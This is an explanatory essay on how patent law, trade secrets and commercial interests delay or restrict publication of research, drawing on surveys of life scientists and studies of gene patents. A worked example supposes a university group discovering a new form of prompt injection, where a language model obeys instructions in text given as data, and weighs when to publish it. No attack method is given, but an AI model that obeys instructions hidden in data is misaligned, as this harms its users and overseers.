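# How patents and commercial incentives affect the disclosure of AI safety research

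## How can a patent or a trade secret delay the publication of research?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail and how to prevent the failures. Some of it produces AI security findings, which are results about how someone can attack an AI system, defend it or make it fail, including test results that embarrass the system's maker. Universities, companies and government institutes all produce these findings. Other people can act on a finding only once its holders make it public, and the holders sometimes have commercial reasons to wait, as they may hope to patent the result, license it or build it into a product that competitors cannot copy.

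The worry that patents delay publication is older than AI safety research. In the United States it grew with the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which lets universities own and license inventions that their staff make with federal money. Universities that do so usually run a technology transfer office, which decides what to patent and looks for companies to license the inventions. *Influence of Technology Transfer on University Research Norms and Practices*, a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes the criticism that followed. Critics feared that universities would delay or restrict publication, limit access to data and research tools, and let commercial prospects steer what their staff study. Whether those fears are justified depends partly on what patent law requires of a researcher, which is fairly little.

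### What a patent grants and what can destroy it

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents*, a patent holder may exclude everyone else from making, using, selling or importing the invention, normally until 20 years after the filing date. In return, the applicant must describe the invention in writing, and that description becomes part of the patent, which anyone can read. The invention must be a process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter, or an improvement to one, and it must be useful, new, and not obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field.

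Publishing research can affect whether an invention can be patented, because a patent requires the invention to be new. Anything already public when the applicant files is prior art, which can bar the patent. Under the U.S. Code, prior art includes earlier patents, printed publications, public use, sales and anything else available to the public. A researcher's own conference talk also counts, unless an exception covers it.

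Under an exception in US law called the grace period, a disclosure that inventors make one year or less before filing does not count against their own application. If the inventors publicly disclosed the subject matter first, somebody else's later disclosure of it does not count against them either.

Europe has no general equivalent. Article 54 of the European Patent Convention, in *Part II* of the European Patent Office's edition, treats as known anything made available to the public before the filing date, whether in writing, in speech, by use or in any other way. According to *C. Novelty*, a digest of decisions by the office's appeal boards, a theoretical possibility of access is enough. The main exceptions are narrow and cover leaks that abuse the applicant's confidence and display at certain official exhibitions. Japan and South Korea do let applicants file up to a year after disclosure,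 but only if they declare the earlier disclosure.

An invention with commercial promise usually needs protection in several countries, so the strictest country's rule tends to determine when the inventors can publish. The National Academies concluded that the lack of a grace period abroad virtually eliminates the benefit of the American one for inventors who need foreign patents. The American grace period of one year can matter a great deal when the US market alone is enough. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published their method for creating transgenic organisms in 1973, and Stanford University's technology transfer office persuaded them to file just before the year ran out. In Europe, their paper would have made the method unpatentable. Science|Business' *European Patent Office survey shows strict novelty requirement is undermining high-potential inventions* (2022) reports that the licences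 earned Stanford and the University of California hundreds of millions of dollars.

The EPO's *The European patent system and the grace period* (2022) reports on interviews with more than 1,100 organisations that had recently applied for European patents. European universities reported postponing a disclosure because of the strict rule for 12.1% of their applications, and said an earlier disclosure had prevented a further 7.8%. Among US companies, prevention was more common than postponement (7.2% against 4.1%), possibly because a grace period at home makes people careless about the rule abroad. These figures are respondents' estimates, but they imply that about seven of every eight university applications required no postponement.

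### Provisional applications and the 18-month rule

An applicant who wants to publish soon can secure a filing date cheaply by submitting a provisional application to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). This first filing needs a full written description of the invention but no formal claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. According to the USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent*, examiners do not review the provisional application, and it lapses after 12 months unless the applicant follows it with a full application. The applicant also has a year from the provisional filing to file abroad and keep the first date.

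The full application can rely on the provisional application's earlier date only for what the provisional text supports, and the applicant cannot add new matter to that text afterwards. If a group files a hurried three-page provisional and then publishes a thorough paper, the paper may be prior art against everything the provisional left out. The National Academies made a similar point about universities, which relied heavily on provisional applications. In 2004 these made up 75% of applications from universities and other non-profit institutions, compared with 30% of all applications at the USPTO. A more detailed filing gives better protection, but takes more time and money than an office with many early-stage inventions may want to spend.

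The USPTO keeps a new patent application confidential until 18 months after the earliest filing date that the applicant relies on, then publishes it promptly (OpenJurist, *35 USC 122*). That date can be the filing date of a provisional application. Before a reform in 2000, the office published only granted patents. According to the EPO's summary, Okada and Nagaoka (2020) found that other inventors became significantly more likely to cite an invention after its application was published, and that the effect was strongest in computing and communications.

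An applicant can avoid the 18-month rule by giving up foreign protection. According to the USPTO's *Requests for Nonpublication*, the applicant must certify on the day of filing that no application for the same invention has been or will be filed in a country that publishes applications at 18 months. An applicant who is undecided about foreign filing cannot certify this. With the certification, the application stays confidential unless the office grants a patent.

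### Trade secrets and defensive publication

A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. It requires no official examination and has no fixed term, but the owner has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. Publication ends the protection at once, so a trade secret is a much stronger reason not to publish than a patent is. Lipkus, Mackie and Singer (2010), in *Guidance for reconciling patent rights and disclosure of findings at scientific meetings*, note that patents may speed disclosure, because inventors without adequate patent protection may choose long-term secrecy. The choice depends partly on whether competitors can inspect the invention. A filter that runs on a company's own servers is easier to keep secret than a device that competitors can buy and take apart.

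Some commercial motives favour publishing. Since any public document is prior art, a group can publish a method to stop others from patenting it, which is called defensive publication. Lipkus and colleagues describe two versions. A group that is behind in a race to file may publish early to block the leader's patent, and a group that has already filed may describe its work as fully as possible so that nobody can patent closely related inventions. But a very full paper can also become prior art against the group's own next application, so a group that plans improvements has a reason to keep quiet even after filing, when its first application is already safe.

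### A worked example

Suppose that on day 0 a university group finds a new form of prompt injection, an attack in which a language model obeys instructions in text it was given as data. The group has a working defence the same day, and a patent attorney would need two weeks to draft a decent provisional application.

| What the group does | When the public can read about it | US patent on the defence | European patent on the defence |
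|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes on day 1 | Day 1 | Open if the group files by day 366 | Lost on day 1 |
| Files on day 14 and publishes later that day | Day 14 | Open; full application due by day 379 | Open; application due by day 379 |
| Files on day 14 and writes no paper | About day 562, when the patent office publishes the application | Open; full application due by day 379 | Open; application due by day 379 |
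| Keeps everything secret | Never, unless someone leaks or rediscovers it | Open until someone else publishes or files first | Open until someone else publishes or files first |

In the second row, the group keeps every patent right it could have had, and readers wait 14 days. That time is for drafting, as patent law sets no minimum wait. Andrea Crottini, who heads technology transfer at the Swiss university EPFL, told Science|Business that filing and publication can fall on the same day, provided that filing comes first. In the third row, the group chose to stay silent for a year and a half. It could have published on day 14 at no risk to what it had filed.

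A delay of six months or two years therefore needs further explanation, and several possible explanations are commercial. The technology transfer office may take months to decide whether an invention is worth patenting. The research group may want to run more experiments so that the patent can claim more. A company that funds the work may insist on time to review the manuscript. The National Academies cite a survey of firms that sponsor university research, in which the average delay in such contracts was four months and some firms required as much as a year.

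A paper can appear long after the patent filing for the same invention. *The grace period in international patent law* (Franzoni and Scellato, 2010) studied the timing of academic inventors' papers, using matched pairs of articles and patents. According to the EPO's account of the figures, the paper appeared on average 2.8 months after filing for inventions with only a US patent, 9.9 months after for US patents with foreign counterparts, and 16.2 months after for patents at the EPO. Franzoni and Scellato conclude that the grace period speeds up communication, and they link the differences to unharmonised law, transaction costs and the presence of a firm among the patent's owners. These gaps may overstate the delay that patents cause, because journals take months to review a paper under any patent rules. A researcher who cannot rely on a grace period also has reason to file earlier, which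 lengthens the gap even if the paper comes out no later. Only 27.4% of the 299 US academic patents in the study had used the grace period.

### Why a defence is easier to patent than a flaw

Patent law treats the two results in the example differently. The discovery that a model obeys hidden instructions is a fact about an existing system. It is not a process or a machine, and bare facts, like scientific principles, cannot be patented. A defence is a sequence of steps that a computer carries out, so it can qualify as a process.

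A software defence does not automatically qualify for a patent, because US law excludes abstract ideas and much software looks like one. The USPTO's *2024 Subject Matter Eligibility Update* guides examiners with a hypothetical case, Example 47, about a neural network that detects anomalies. *Practical applications of recent USPTO patent eligibility examples*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that a claim to a method of using the network was ineligible, while a claim to a method of using it against malicious network traffic was eligible. The eligible method also drops the harmful packets and blocks further traffic from their source. Jones IPL, another firm, attributes the different outcome to those steps, which improve network security in a specific way. Example 47 addresses only eligibility, and a real defence would still have to be new and not obvious.

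A researcher could also try to patent an attack by presenting it as a procedure for testing models. The patent's commercial value would be doubtful, because it could bring in money from firms that sell security products but not from criminals, who would use the attack without a licence.

Seeking a patent on the defence can also delay publication of the attack. Once the attack is public, other researchers will look for defences, and one of them may publish the same filter on day 60. The US grace period would not help the group then, because it protects inventors from someone else's independent disclosure only if they have already disclosed the same subject matter themselves. In Europe, the group's own attack paper is also prior art, and an examiner may say that it made the defence obvious. Lipkus and colleagues warn researchers that even naming the problem they are working on can count against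 them in this way. A group that wants the patent therefore has a reason to release nothing until it has filed on the defence.

### Five effects on disclosure

Commercial motives can do more than delay the publication of a finding. Breschi, Lissoni and Montobbio (2010) distinguish several fears about academic patenting, including suspended publication, selective publication, less informal exchange and a drift away from basic research, and present data on Italian academic inventors that challenge them. For AI security findings, it helps to consider five effects separately, because evidence about one is poor evidence about another.

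Publication delay, the time researchers hold a finished result before making it public, is the easiest form of withholding to study because it can be measured from dates. Omission of detail is harder to detect because the paper comes out on time but lacks a step that readers need. Patents discourage omission because the application must fully describe the invention, whereas trade secrets encourage it. The National Academies had no doubt that researchers sometimes leave out such information, but found no systematic study of how often or why, and thought such a study would be extremely hard to do.

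Researchers may also publish a complete account of their work but refuse to share the data or code behind it. In a survey of biomedical researchers cited by the National Academies, exclusion from research materials was a real concern, but owners rarely used patents to exclude anyone. The closest equivalents to these materials in AI security are collections of attack prompts, test code and the weights of trained models, all of which their holders can withhold without a patent.

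After a defence is published, anyone can read about it, but once a patent on it issues, nobody may run it without the holder's permission. The holder can also claim a reasonable royalty for earlier use, back to the publication of the application, from anyone who knew of the application and used what the patent finally covers in substantially the same form. US universities have no general research exemption. If many owners hold such rights over one line of work, each can refuse permission, and people may use the work too little, a problem economists call an anticommons.

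The fifth effect is a change in what researchers choose to study. Those who expect to earn money from defences may spend less time looking for flaws, but this cannot be detected from any single paper. Most of the studies that the National Academies reviewed found no appreciable shift in what academics with commercial interests worked on. According to the review, even a proven shift would count as harm only if the earlier balance between basic and applied work had been the right one.

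### Other reasons for silence

A researcher who has applied for a patent may withhold results for other reasons. The best documented is scientific competition. Scientists hide results from rivals in order to be first, and observers complained about this before the Bayh-Dole Act. Some studies that the National Academies cite suggest that intellectual property affects secrecy far less than competition or commercial motives in general do. Competition can also shorten a delay, since a researcher who fears a rival has a strong reason to publish quickly.

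Two further reasons for delaying publication matter more in security work than in most of biology. One is that the finding may be hazardous information, a true result whose publication could help someone cause harm, such as a working attack on a widely used model. If hazard is the real motive, a group with nothing to sell should be as reluctant to publish as a company, and both should be more willing to say that a flaw exists than to explain how to exploit it.

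The other is time for repair. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and publish after an agreed period. If the maker in the example asks for 90 days, the paper appears on day 90 at the earliest, and a patent filing on day 14 does not delay it further. The order still matters, because telling a company that owes no duty of confidence may count as public disclosure. Lipkus and colleagues point out that even with a signed agreement, the inventor has only a claim for damages if the other side breaks it before the filing. A group that wants a European patent therefore has some reason to file before it warns the maker. Doing so delays the warning by the two weeks of drafting, and the product's users bear the risk during that time.

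Research can also go unpublished because writing it up takes time. Researchers have the least incentive to write up unfavourable or inconclusive tests, which bring them little credit. Outsiders cannot tell whether a paper was suppressed or never written. Even the people involved inside a company can find it hard to tell, because an employer that gains nothing from a paper has little reason to pay for the weeks it takes to write.

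## How often did life scientists delay or withhold results, and why?

Most of the evidence on delayed publication comes from surveys of life scientists at American universities. Starting in the mid-1990s, David Blumenthal, Eric Campbell and their colleagues asked thousands of these scientists whether they had held back a paper, refused another researcher's request or kept quiet at a conference, and why.

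### Delays of more than six months

A survey published in 1997 by Blumenthal and colleagues received 2,167 replies, a response rate of 64%, from faculty at universities with funding from the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research. Of those who replied, 19.8% had delayed a publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Secrecy and publication* lists their reasons: to allow for a patent application, to protect their scientific lead, to slow the spread of undesired results, to negotiate over a patent, and to settle disputes about who owned the intellectual property. Hong and Walsh's *For Money or Glory?* (2008) reports that patents were the most common reason, closely followed by scientific priority.

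Undesired results were another common reason for delay. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* (Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues, 2014) reports this reason for 28% of those who had delayed, or about 5.5% of all respondents. The figure includes both self-censorship and delays imposed by sponsors. In an example of the latter, Boots Pharmaceuticals tried to stop researchers at the University of California at San Francisco from publishing a finding that its thyroid drug, Synthroid, worked no better than generic versions.

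Delays were more common among faculty who had research ties to industry or were commercialising their own work. Blumenthal and colleagues did not consider withholding widespread, but they found more of it among the "most productive and entrepreneurial faculty".

The 19.8% figure counts scientists rather than papers, so someone who published 20 papers and held back one counts the same as someone who held back everything. The six-month threshold also excludes delays of the few weeks that a patent filing normally takes, so the survey mostly counted people who had waited longer than patent law required.

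### What companies and universities required

The Australian Law Reform Commission reports that in a 1994 survey of 210 life-science companies that sponsored research, 58% required publication delays of more than six months. NIH guidance considers 30 to 60 days reasonable for filing a patent and checking a manuscript for confidential information. *Data-Sharing and Data-Withholding in the Genetics and the Life Sciences* (Campbell and Bendavid, 2003) reports that more than 80% of sponsoring companies at least sometimes required academics to keep results secret before a patent filing.

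Publication delays look less severe when counted by agreement than by company. An NIH review found that 20% of research relationships between universities and industry let the company delay publication for more than six months. Thursby and Thursby (1999), as reported by Hong and Walsh, found a right to delay in 32% of sponsored research agreements, with an average delay of 2.6 months. The counts by agreement and by company can both be right, because a company with many contracts may insist on a long delay in only a few of them. Thursby and Thursby also found that 58% of the agreements let the sponsor delete information from a paper before submission. A survey about delay misses such deletions, although readers may lose more from a missing method than from a wait of a few months.

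Many universities did not prohibit agreements that restricted publication. Campbell and Bendavid surveyed senior technology transfer officers at the 100 universities with the most NIH funding in 2001, and 79 replied. Of these, 47% said their university prohibited agreements that delayed publication beyond the time needed to file a patent, and 72% said it prohibited research that could never be published without the sponsor's consent.

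The officers also had reasons to prefer that researchers not disclose their results. In the previous year, 94% of them had lost at least one foreign patent application because their researchers had already published, and half had lost an existing commercial partner for the same reason. Almost all (98.7%) thought that academics should share freely with each other after publication, but only 30.5% thought they should do so before publication.

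### Refused requests and silence at conferences

Campbell and colleagues (2002) asked what happened when one academic requested the data, information or materials behind another's published paper. Their 2000 survey drew replies from 1,849 geneticists and other life scientists, about 64% of those they approached. Among geneticists who had made such requests, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, and 28% of geneticists said refusals had left them unable to confirm published work.

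Although 47% of the scientists who made requests had been refused at least once, colleagues turned down only 10% of all requests. If each request has a one in ten chance of refusal, a scientist who makes six requests in three years has a 47% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.9⁶). In a 2003 survey, *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 23% of life-science trainees had also been refused a request about published work.

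Only 12% of the geneticists admitted to refusing a request themselves. Of those who had intentionally withheld something, 80% cited the effort of producing it, 64% wanted to protect a student's or junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53% wanted to protect their own. Commercial activity predicted refusal in the statistical analysis, but so did receiving many requests.

Scientists were more guarded before publication. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* (2002) describes a survey of 1,820 geneticists, about 30% of whom had withheld unpublished results from other academics in the previous three years. Of those who withheld results, 75% rated protecting students' ability to publish as a "very important" reason, 67% said the same of protecting their own ability to publish, and 21% said it of agreements with industry sponsors. That 21% is roughly 6% of all the geneticists in the sample.

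Scientists' personal finances mattered somewhat more than research funding. In the survey, 12% of geneticists with no industry ties said they "usually" or "always" held back at professional conferences, compared with 15% of those whose ties were limited to support for their work and 19% of those who stood to gain personally, for example as company owners or consultants. Even in the last group, about four out of five did not habitually hold back.

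In 2006 Blumenthal and colleagues published a broader measure of withholding. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* explains that it included scientists who had avoided disclosing unpublished work in conversation, seminars or conference talks, and those who had left information out of a manuscript or delayed it for more than six months to protect a scientific lead or commercial value. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld something by that definition. Scientists who consulted for companies or owned shares in them again withheld more.

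The 47% and 44% figures are higher than the 19.8% from 1997 mainly because they use a much broader definition, which includes being guarded in casual conversation. *Codifying Collegiality* (Pham-Kanter, Zinner and Campbell, 2014) dates them to the survey of 2000, not 2006; the paper's own 2013 survey was about funders' policies. The three percentages come from different questions, so they should not be read as a rising trend.

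### Whether withholding increased

A 2006–07 repeat of the faculty survey, covering about 2,000 scientists at 50 universities, offers a better comparison. More than half had ties to the drug, biotechnology or medical device industry, but the share with industry research funding had fallen from 28% in 1995 to 20%, according to Landers (2009). Kneller and colleagues report that 5% of industry-funded faculty had delayed a publication by more than six months to hold back undesired results, compared with 1% of other faculty. Since a fifth of faculty had industry funding, that is about 1.8% overall, down from 5.5% in the 1997 survey.

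The comparison is rough because the samples are separate, but the drop is large. The spread of university rules may explain part of it. Kneller and colleagues note that most American and Canadian research universities now have written policies that allow sponsors only limited delays, usually of less than six months, to file patents and remove their own confidential information. Industry-funded scientists were still five times as likely as others to report a delay of this kind.

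Scientists have become less willing to talk about unfinished work. Hong and Walsh compared a 1966 survey of American academics with a 1998 survey in which experimental biologists, mathematicians and physicists answered nearly the same questions.

| Field | Did not feel safe discussing current work with everyone in the field, 1966 | Same, 1998 | At least slightly worried that a rival would get there first, 1966 | Same, 1998 |
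|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental biology | 55% | 87% | 63% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 45% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Physics | 48% | 64% | 68% | 67% |

Biologists became more secretive and more worried about rivals during a period when American universities went from 434 patents a year in 1983 to several thousand. The timing fits a commercial explanation and a competitive one equally well. But physicists also became more secretive without becoming more worried about rivals, so competition cannot fully explain the increase in secrecy. The surveys differ in quality, with response rates of 89% in 1966 and 51% in 1998.

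To separate the two explanations, Hong and Walsh compared individual scientists in the 1998 survey. Worry about rivals was the strongest predictor of secrecy. Each step up a four-point scale of worry was associated with roughly double the odds that a scientist was more secretive. After accounting for this worry, biologists who had applied for a patent were no more secretive than other biologists. Industry funding was associated with more secrecy, although that result weakened when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers. Having collaborators in industry was associated with less secrecy. With only about 200 scientists in the sample, the model could easily have missed a moderate effect of patenting. The measure of secrecy was also based on how safe scientists felt talking about their work, and a scientist can talk freely about a project while holding back the paper.

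### A test that does not rely on scientists' own accounts

Scientists may not remember their delays or may not want to admit them, so Grushcow (2004), in *Measuring Secrecy*, examined what they had presented at scientific meetings. Meetings are a good place to look for secrecy before publication because researchers commonly present work there well before the journal article appears, and because a talk or printed abstract can count as prior art.

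Scientists who sought patents held back their results. According to Lipkus and colleagues, academic and nationally funded scientists who were not seeking a patent presented their abstracts more than a year earlier than scientists who were. Drafting an application takes far less than a year. Part of the gap may reflect the kind of work, since a patentable invention may need more experiments before anyone is ready to show it, and a company with a stake in it may have its own reasons for silence.

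Grushcow also found that university scientists had become more secretive even when they were not seeking patents. Grushcow considers this a further drawback of the patent system, with no invention or product to offset it. Patents could have this effect because scientists who have not decided whether to patent must be as secretive as those who will, and a department in which several people keep quiet may teach its students to do the same. If that happened, comparing patent seekers with their colleagues understates the effect of patents, because the colleagues have become more secretive too.

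However, growing competition for jobs, grants and credit would produce the same pattern, and Hong and Walsh's figures for biologists suggest that competition did grow. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with similar scientists who had no prospect of patenting.

### Synthetic biologists in Australia

More recently, McLennan and Maslen (2025) studied how scientists make these decisions in *“Open science” meets commercial realities*. In 2021 and 2022, they interviewed 15 scientists and seven commercialisation professionals in Australian synthetic biology, a field that redesigns organisms and genetic parts for practical uses. The sample was small, and other participants had suggested some of the people in it, so the interviews cannot show how common a practice is, but they can explain the reasons behind survey answers.

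Most of the scientists described their field as open and their colleagues as generous, but they became more careful when a result might be worth money. One university scientist would share anything "fundamentally academic", but would hold back a commercially relevant result if the person asking might compete to commercialise it. Two university scientists both said they hesitated because sharing could put a patent at risk or let someone steal the idea. Scientists on commercially funded projects said that, under their contracts, they could share nothing without approval.

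The scientists could often tell in advance which of their projects were commercial. The technology transfer staff were less sure, and one pointed out that people sometimes recognise commercial value only afterwards. An office that cannot tell which results are valuable has a reason to keep all of them quiet. One scientist's commercialisation office wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain stage of the patent process. The group told the office what it wanted to disclose, and when the office said no, the group did what it thought appropriate. Another scientist deposited genetic material in a public repository without telling the office.

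Some scientists withheld materials while appearing to share them. Journals often require a statement that materials are openly available, and scientists commonly send materials under a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the terms on which one laboratory supplies another. One scientist told McLennan and Maslen that some researchers deliberately make these agreements so unreasonable that nobody will sign them. The motive can just as easily be academic rivalry as money. A survey that asked only whether researchers had refused a request might miss this practice.

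Company review can also take longer than the contract suggests. In *How Do Scientists Define Openness?*, another interview study, a researcher described industrial partners who had 30 to 60 days to check each paper but also used "delaying tactics". Some results stay hidden even without these pressures. An Australian university scientist complained that failed experiments rarely become available, so other groups waste time repeating them.

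### How much of the delay comes from patenting

The surveys rely on scientists to report their own motives. Respondents may find it easier to say that a request was too much work, or that a student's career was at stake, than to admit to protecting a future licence fee. If so, the surveys understate commercial motives. Grushcow's results partly support this. The gap at scientific meetings is larger than scientists' stated reasons for keeping quiet before publication would suggest, since industry agreements came far behind academic credit among those reasons.

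Survey results could overstate the role of commercial motives because scientists who publish more have more chances to report "at least one" delay in three years. If every paper has a 2% chance of a long delay, a scientist who publishes five papers in that time has about a 10% chance of reporting one, and a scientist who publishes twenty has about a 33% chance. If the scientists with patents are also the ones who publish most, their number of papers explains some of the link between patents and delay. Statistical models can adjust for this, as Hong and Walsh's does, but simple percentages do not.

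"Commercial activity" is also a broader category than patenting. Hong and Walsh point out that Blumenthal, Campbell and their colleagues counted scientists as commercially active if they had a patent application, a patent, a licence, a trade secret, a product or a start-up company. A link between commercial activity and secrecy therefore doesn't show which of these is responsible, and trade secrets discourage publication much more than patents do.

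The evidence is most consistent for delay. *Balancing act* (2024), a study of Chilean university researchers, found that those who had patented before were more likely to delay publishing patentable results, but no more likely to refuse requests for their research results. This is what one would expect from patent law, because the need for secrecy ends once the application is filed.

Patents and competition can also give scientists separate reasons to delay the same result. A new laboratory method may be worth both a patent and a prestigious paper, and withholding it for six months protects both. If each reason is enough to make a scientist wait, removing only one does not speed up publication. Walsh told The Scientist, in *Tying Up Science*, that the problem was scientific competition combined with commercial interests more broadly, not patents as such.

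None of these surveys asked scientists what they would have done if no patent had been possible, so any estimate of patenting's share involves judgement. In the 1997 survey, patents were the most common reason for delay, and 28% of those who delayed cited undesired results, so more than 28% must have cited patents. Some of them were also protecting a lead over rivals and would have waited anyway. A fair estimate is that patenting accounted for a quarter to a half of delays longer than six months, which would mean it affected 5% to 10% of life-science faculty over three years. Even the lower figure would be too high if most of the patent seekers were also racing a rival.

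Patent law required little of this delay, because scientists can publish a paper the same day they file a patent application. Patents probably explain a much smaller proportion of refusals to share after publication. Scientists who refused mostly cited the effort involved and the papers they or their students still hoped to write.

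## Did patents stop other life scientists from building on results?

By the late 1990s, many biologists feared that universities and companies had patented so many genes, cell lines and laboratory methods that researchers could no longer build on each other's results. If they were right, prompt publication was less useful than it seemed, because readers could not use what they learned.

### The anticommons argument

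Two law professors, Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg, set out this fear in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, a 1998 article in *Science*. An anticommons is the reverse of a common pasture, which people tend to overuse because nobody can turn them away. *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (Eisenberg, 2008) restates the argument that too many rights over early research results can hold back later research and product development, because collecting all the licences takes too much time and money.

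The chance of getting every permission falls quickly as owners multiply. The figures below assume that the owners decide independently.

| Owners whose permission the project needs | Chance that all agree, if each agrees 95% of the time | Chance that all agree, if each agrees 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

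Even if every patent owner agrees to license, the combined royalties can be too high. If ten owners each want 3% of sales, the developer owes 30% before paying for anything else. Eisenberg describes a study for the German government in which Joseph Straus and colleagues interviewed people at 25 companies, research institutes and clinics. The interviewees could tolerate one to three licences per product, but said that products increasingly needed seven or more, which put those products' commercial prospects at risk.

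It is hard to tell from a count of patents how many owners' permission a project needs. Heller and Eisenberg pointed to more than 100 US patents whose claims mentioned the adrenergic receptor, a protein that many drugs act on. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) describes two replies. After a quick check of the patents, Rochelle Seide and Janet MacLeod thought a researcher might need only a few licences. John Doll, who ran biotechnology examination at the US patent office, wrote that a patent on a gene covers every use of it, including uses the patent does not mention. Courts have ruled on very few gene patents, so nobody knows how broadly they would read the rest.

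The table also assumes that researchers ask for permission, which many of them do not.

### Citations before and after a patent

A single owner can restrict research too. In the early 1980s, Philip Leder's laboratory at Harvard engineered a mouse highly prone to cancer. Leder published the work in 1984, the patent was issued in 1988, and the chemical company DuPont held an exclusive licence. *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (Murray and Stern, 2005) reports that DuPont claimed royalties on whatever scientists discovered or developed with the mouse, demanded to review their articles before publication, and limited informal sharing between laboratories. The NIH later negotiated easier terms.

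The mouse is an example of a patent-paper pair, a patent and a scientific paper that disclose the same discovery. Murray and Stern used such pairs to test whether patents reduce the use of published results. A patent usually issues years after the paper comes out, so they could compare how much other scientists used the same discovery before and after the patent was in force. Simply comparing patented discoveries with unpatented ones would be misleading, because people may patent the more important ones.

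Murray and Stern took all 340 research articles that *Nature Biotechnology* published from 1997 to 1999 and found US patents for 169 of them. On average, the patent issued 37.5 months after the article. The patent office kept nearly all of these applications secret until the grant, so the grant could come as news to other researchers. Murray and Stern counted citations to each article year by year. Citations rise and fall as an article ages, so they used the whole sample, including the unpatented articles, to estimate the normal pattern. They then checked whether citations departed from that pattern after the grant.

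Citations fell by 9% to 17% relative to that pattern, depending on the statistical model. The average article received about nine citations a year, so the loss was roughly one citation a year. Murray and Stern interpret this to mean that between one in eleven and one in six researchers who would have built on the paper did something else. The effect grew with time. Four years after the grant, citations were more than 25% below their pre-grant level, although the estimates for individual years are imprecise.

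In line with the anticommons argument, the fall was larger when the patent cited more earlier patents, a rough sign of a crowded field, or had more claims. By the same argument, the fall should also have been larger for research tools, such as laboratory methods and cell lines, but Murray and Stern found no such difference. The fall was concentrated among papers whose authors all worked in the public sector. Murray and Stern suggest that scientists already avoided building on companies' discoveries because they expected them to be patented, but were surprised when a university took out a patent.

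The main weakness of the method is that citations to patented articles might have declined faster than citations to unpatented ones even without the patents. A patent lawyer who read the abstracts of 34 unpatented articles for Murray and Stern judged 27 clearly patentable, so the two groups probably described similar kinds of work. Murray and Stern also repeated part of the analysis with patented articles alone, using differences in how long each patent took to issue, and found a 14% to 17% fall in citations. Citations are still an imperfect measure of use, because a laboratory that uses a patented method without permission has some reason not to disclose it, and a company that keeps its results secret doesn't publish citations to the work it used.

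### Genes that Celera held under contract

The sequencing of the human genome is a larger test, though the restrictions came from a contract rather than a patent. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its gene sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and released an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001. Anyone who wanted Celera's version of a gene had to accept the company's terms until the public project sequenced the same gene, and the public project had sequenced all of them by 2003.

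*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) reports that academics could use the data without charge for non-commercial research and publish their findings, but nobody could pass the data on. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. They paid even though it was publicly known that the genes would be free within two years.

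Celera held 1,682 genes in this way, about 6% of all known human genes. Williams compared them with 2,851 other genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and 3.0% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4%. Part of this gap arose because the public project had deliberately targeted some genes with known medical value, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had already published about each gene, the gap in publications shrank by more than half but did not close.

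Williams therefore ran two further tests that did not compare Celera's genes with other genes. The first followed each gene over time. A gene had about 0.11 fewer publications a year while Celera's terms applied than it did afterwards, a large difference when the average for all genes was 0.24. The second compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes became public later, so the delay was close to random. New papers on the later group soon appeared at the same rate as those on the earlier group, but knowledge of the traits and diseases linked to the later genes did not catch up. The results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for one year of restriction.

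Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. The loss to science as a whole may have been smaller, because researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead. Competition from Celera may also have sped up the public project, which would have made all of this research happen sooner.

The terms deterred academics even though they could use the data free of charge. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether the ban on redistributing data stopped her from sharing it with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to find commercial uses for their work later and could not tell when it would stop counting as academic. Companies had a different problem, because negotiating a licence meant telling Celera what they planned to make, and Celera was developing genetic products of its own.

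### Genes with granted and refused patents

Sampat and Williams then asked whether patents on genes had the same effect as Celera's contracts. About 14% of patented genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 6% of unpatented ones. This difference mostly reflected which genes people chose to patent, rather than an effect of the patents. Scientists had published more about the patented genes for decades before anyone patented them.

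It was fairer to compare genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The reform of 2000 made this possible, because most unsuccessful applications filed from late that November also became public. Sampat and Williams identified 15,524 genes in applications filed after the reform. By 2010, applicants had obtained patents on 4,858 of them but none on the other 10,666. Before the applications were filed, the two groups had attracted similar numbers of scientific papers and drug trials.

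Patented and unpatented genes continued to attract similar amounts of later work afterwards. Depending on the measure, the results generally rule out an average rise or fall of more than 5% to 15%. The results are least certain for diagnostic tests. Patented genes were 0.9 percentage points less likely to be used in one, against an average of 12%, and the data are compatible with a relative fall of up to 17%.

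Examiners might still have refused patents for reasons connected with a gene's usefulness, which would bias the comparison. Sampat and Williams checked this with a second method based on differences between examiners. The patent office sends each application to a group that specializes in its technology, where a supervisor assigns it to an examiner. Some supervisors go by the last digit of the application number, and interviews with examiners revealed no sign that supervisors matched promising applications with particular people. Some examiners grant far more patents than others, so an applicant who happens to get a lenient one is more likely to receive a patent, for reasons unrelated to the gene.

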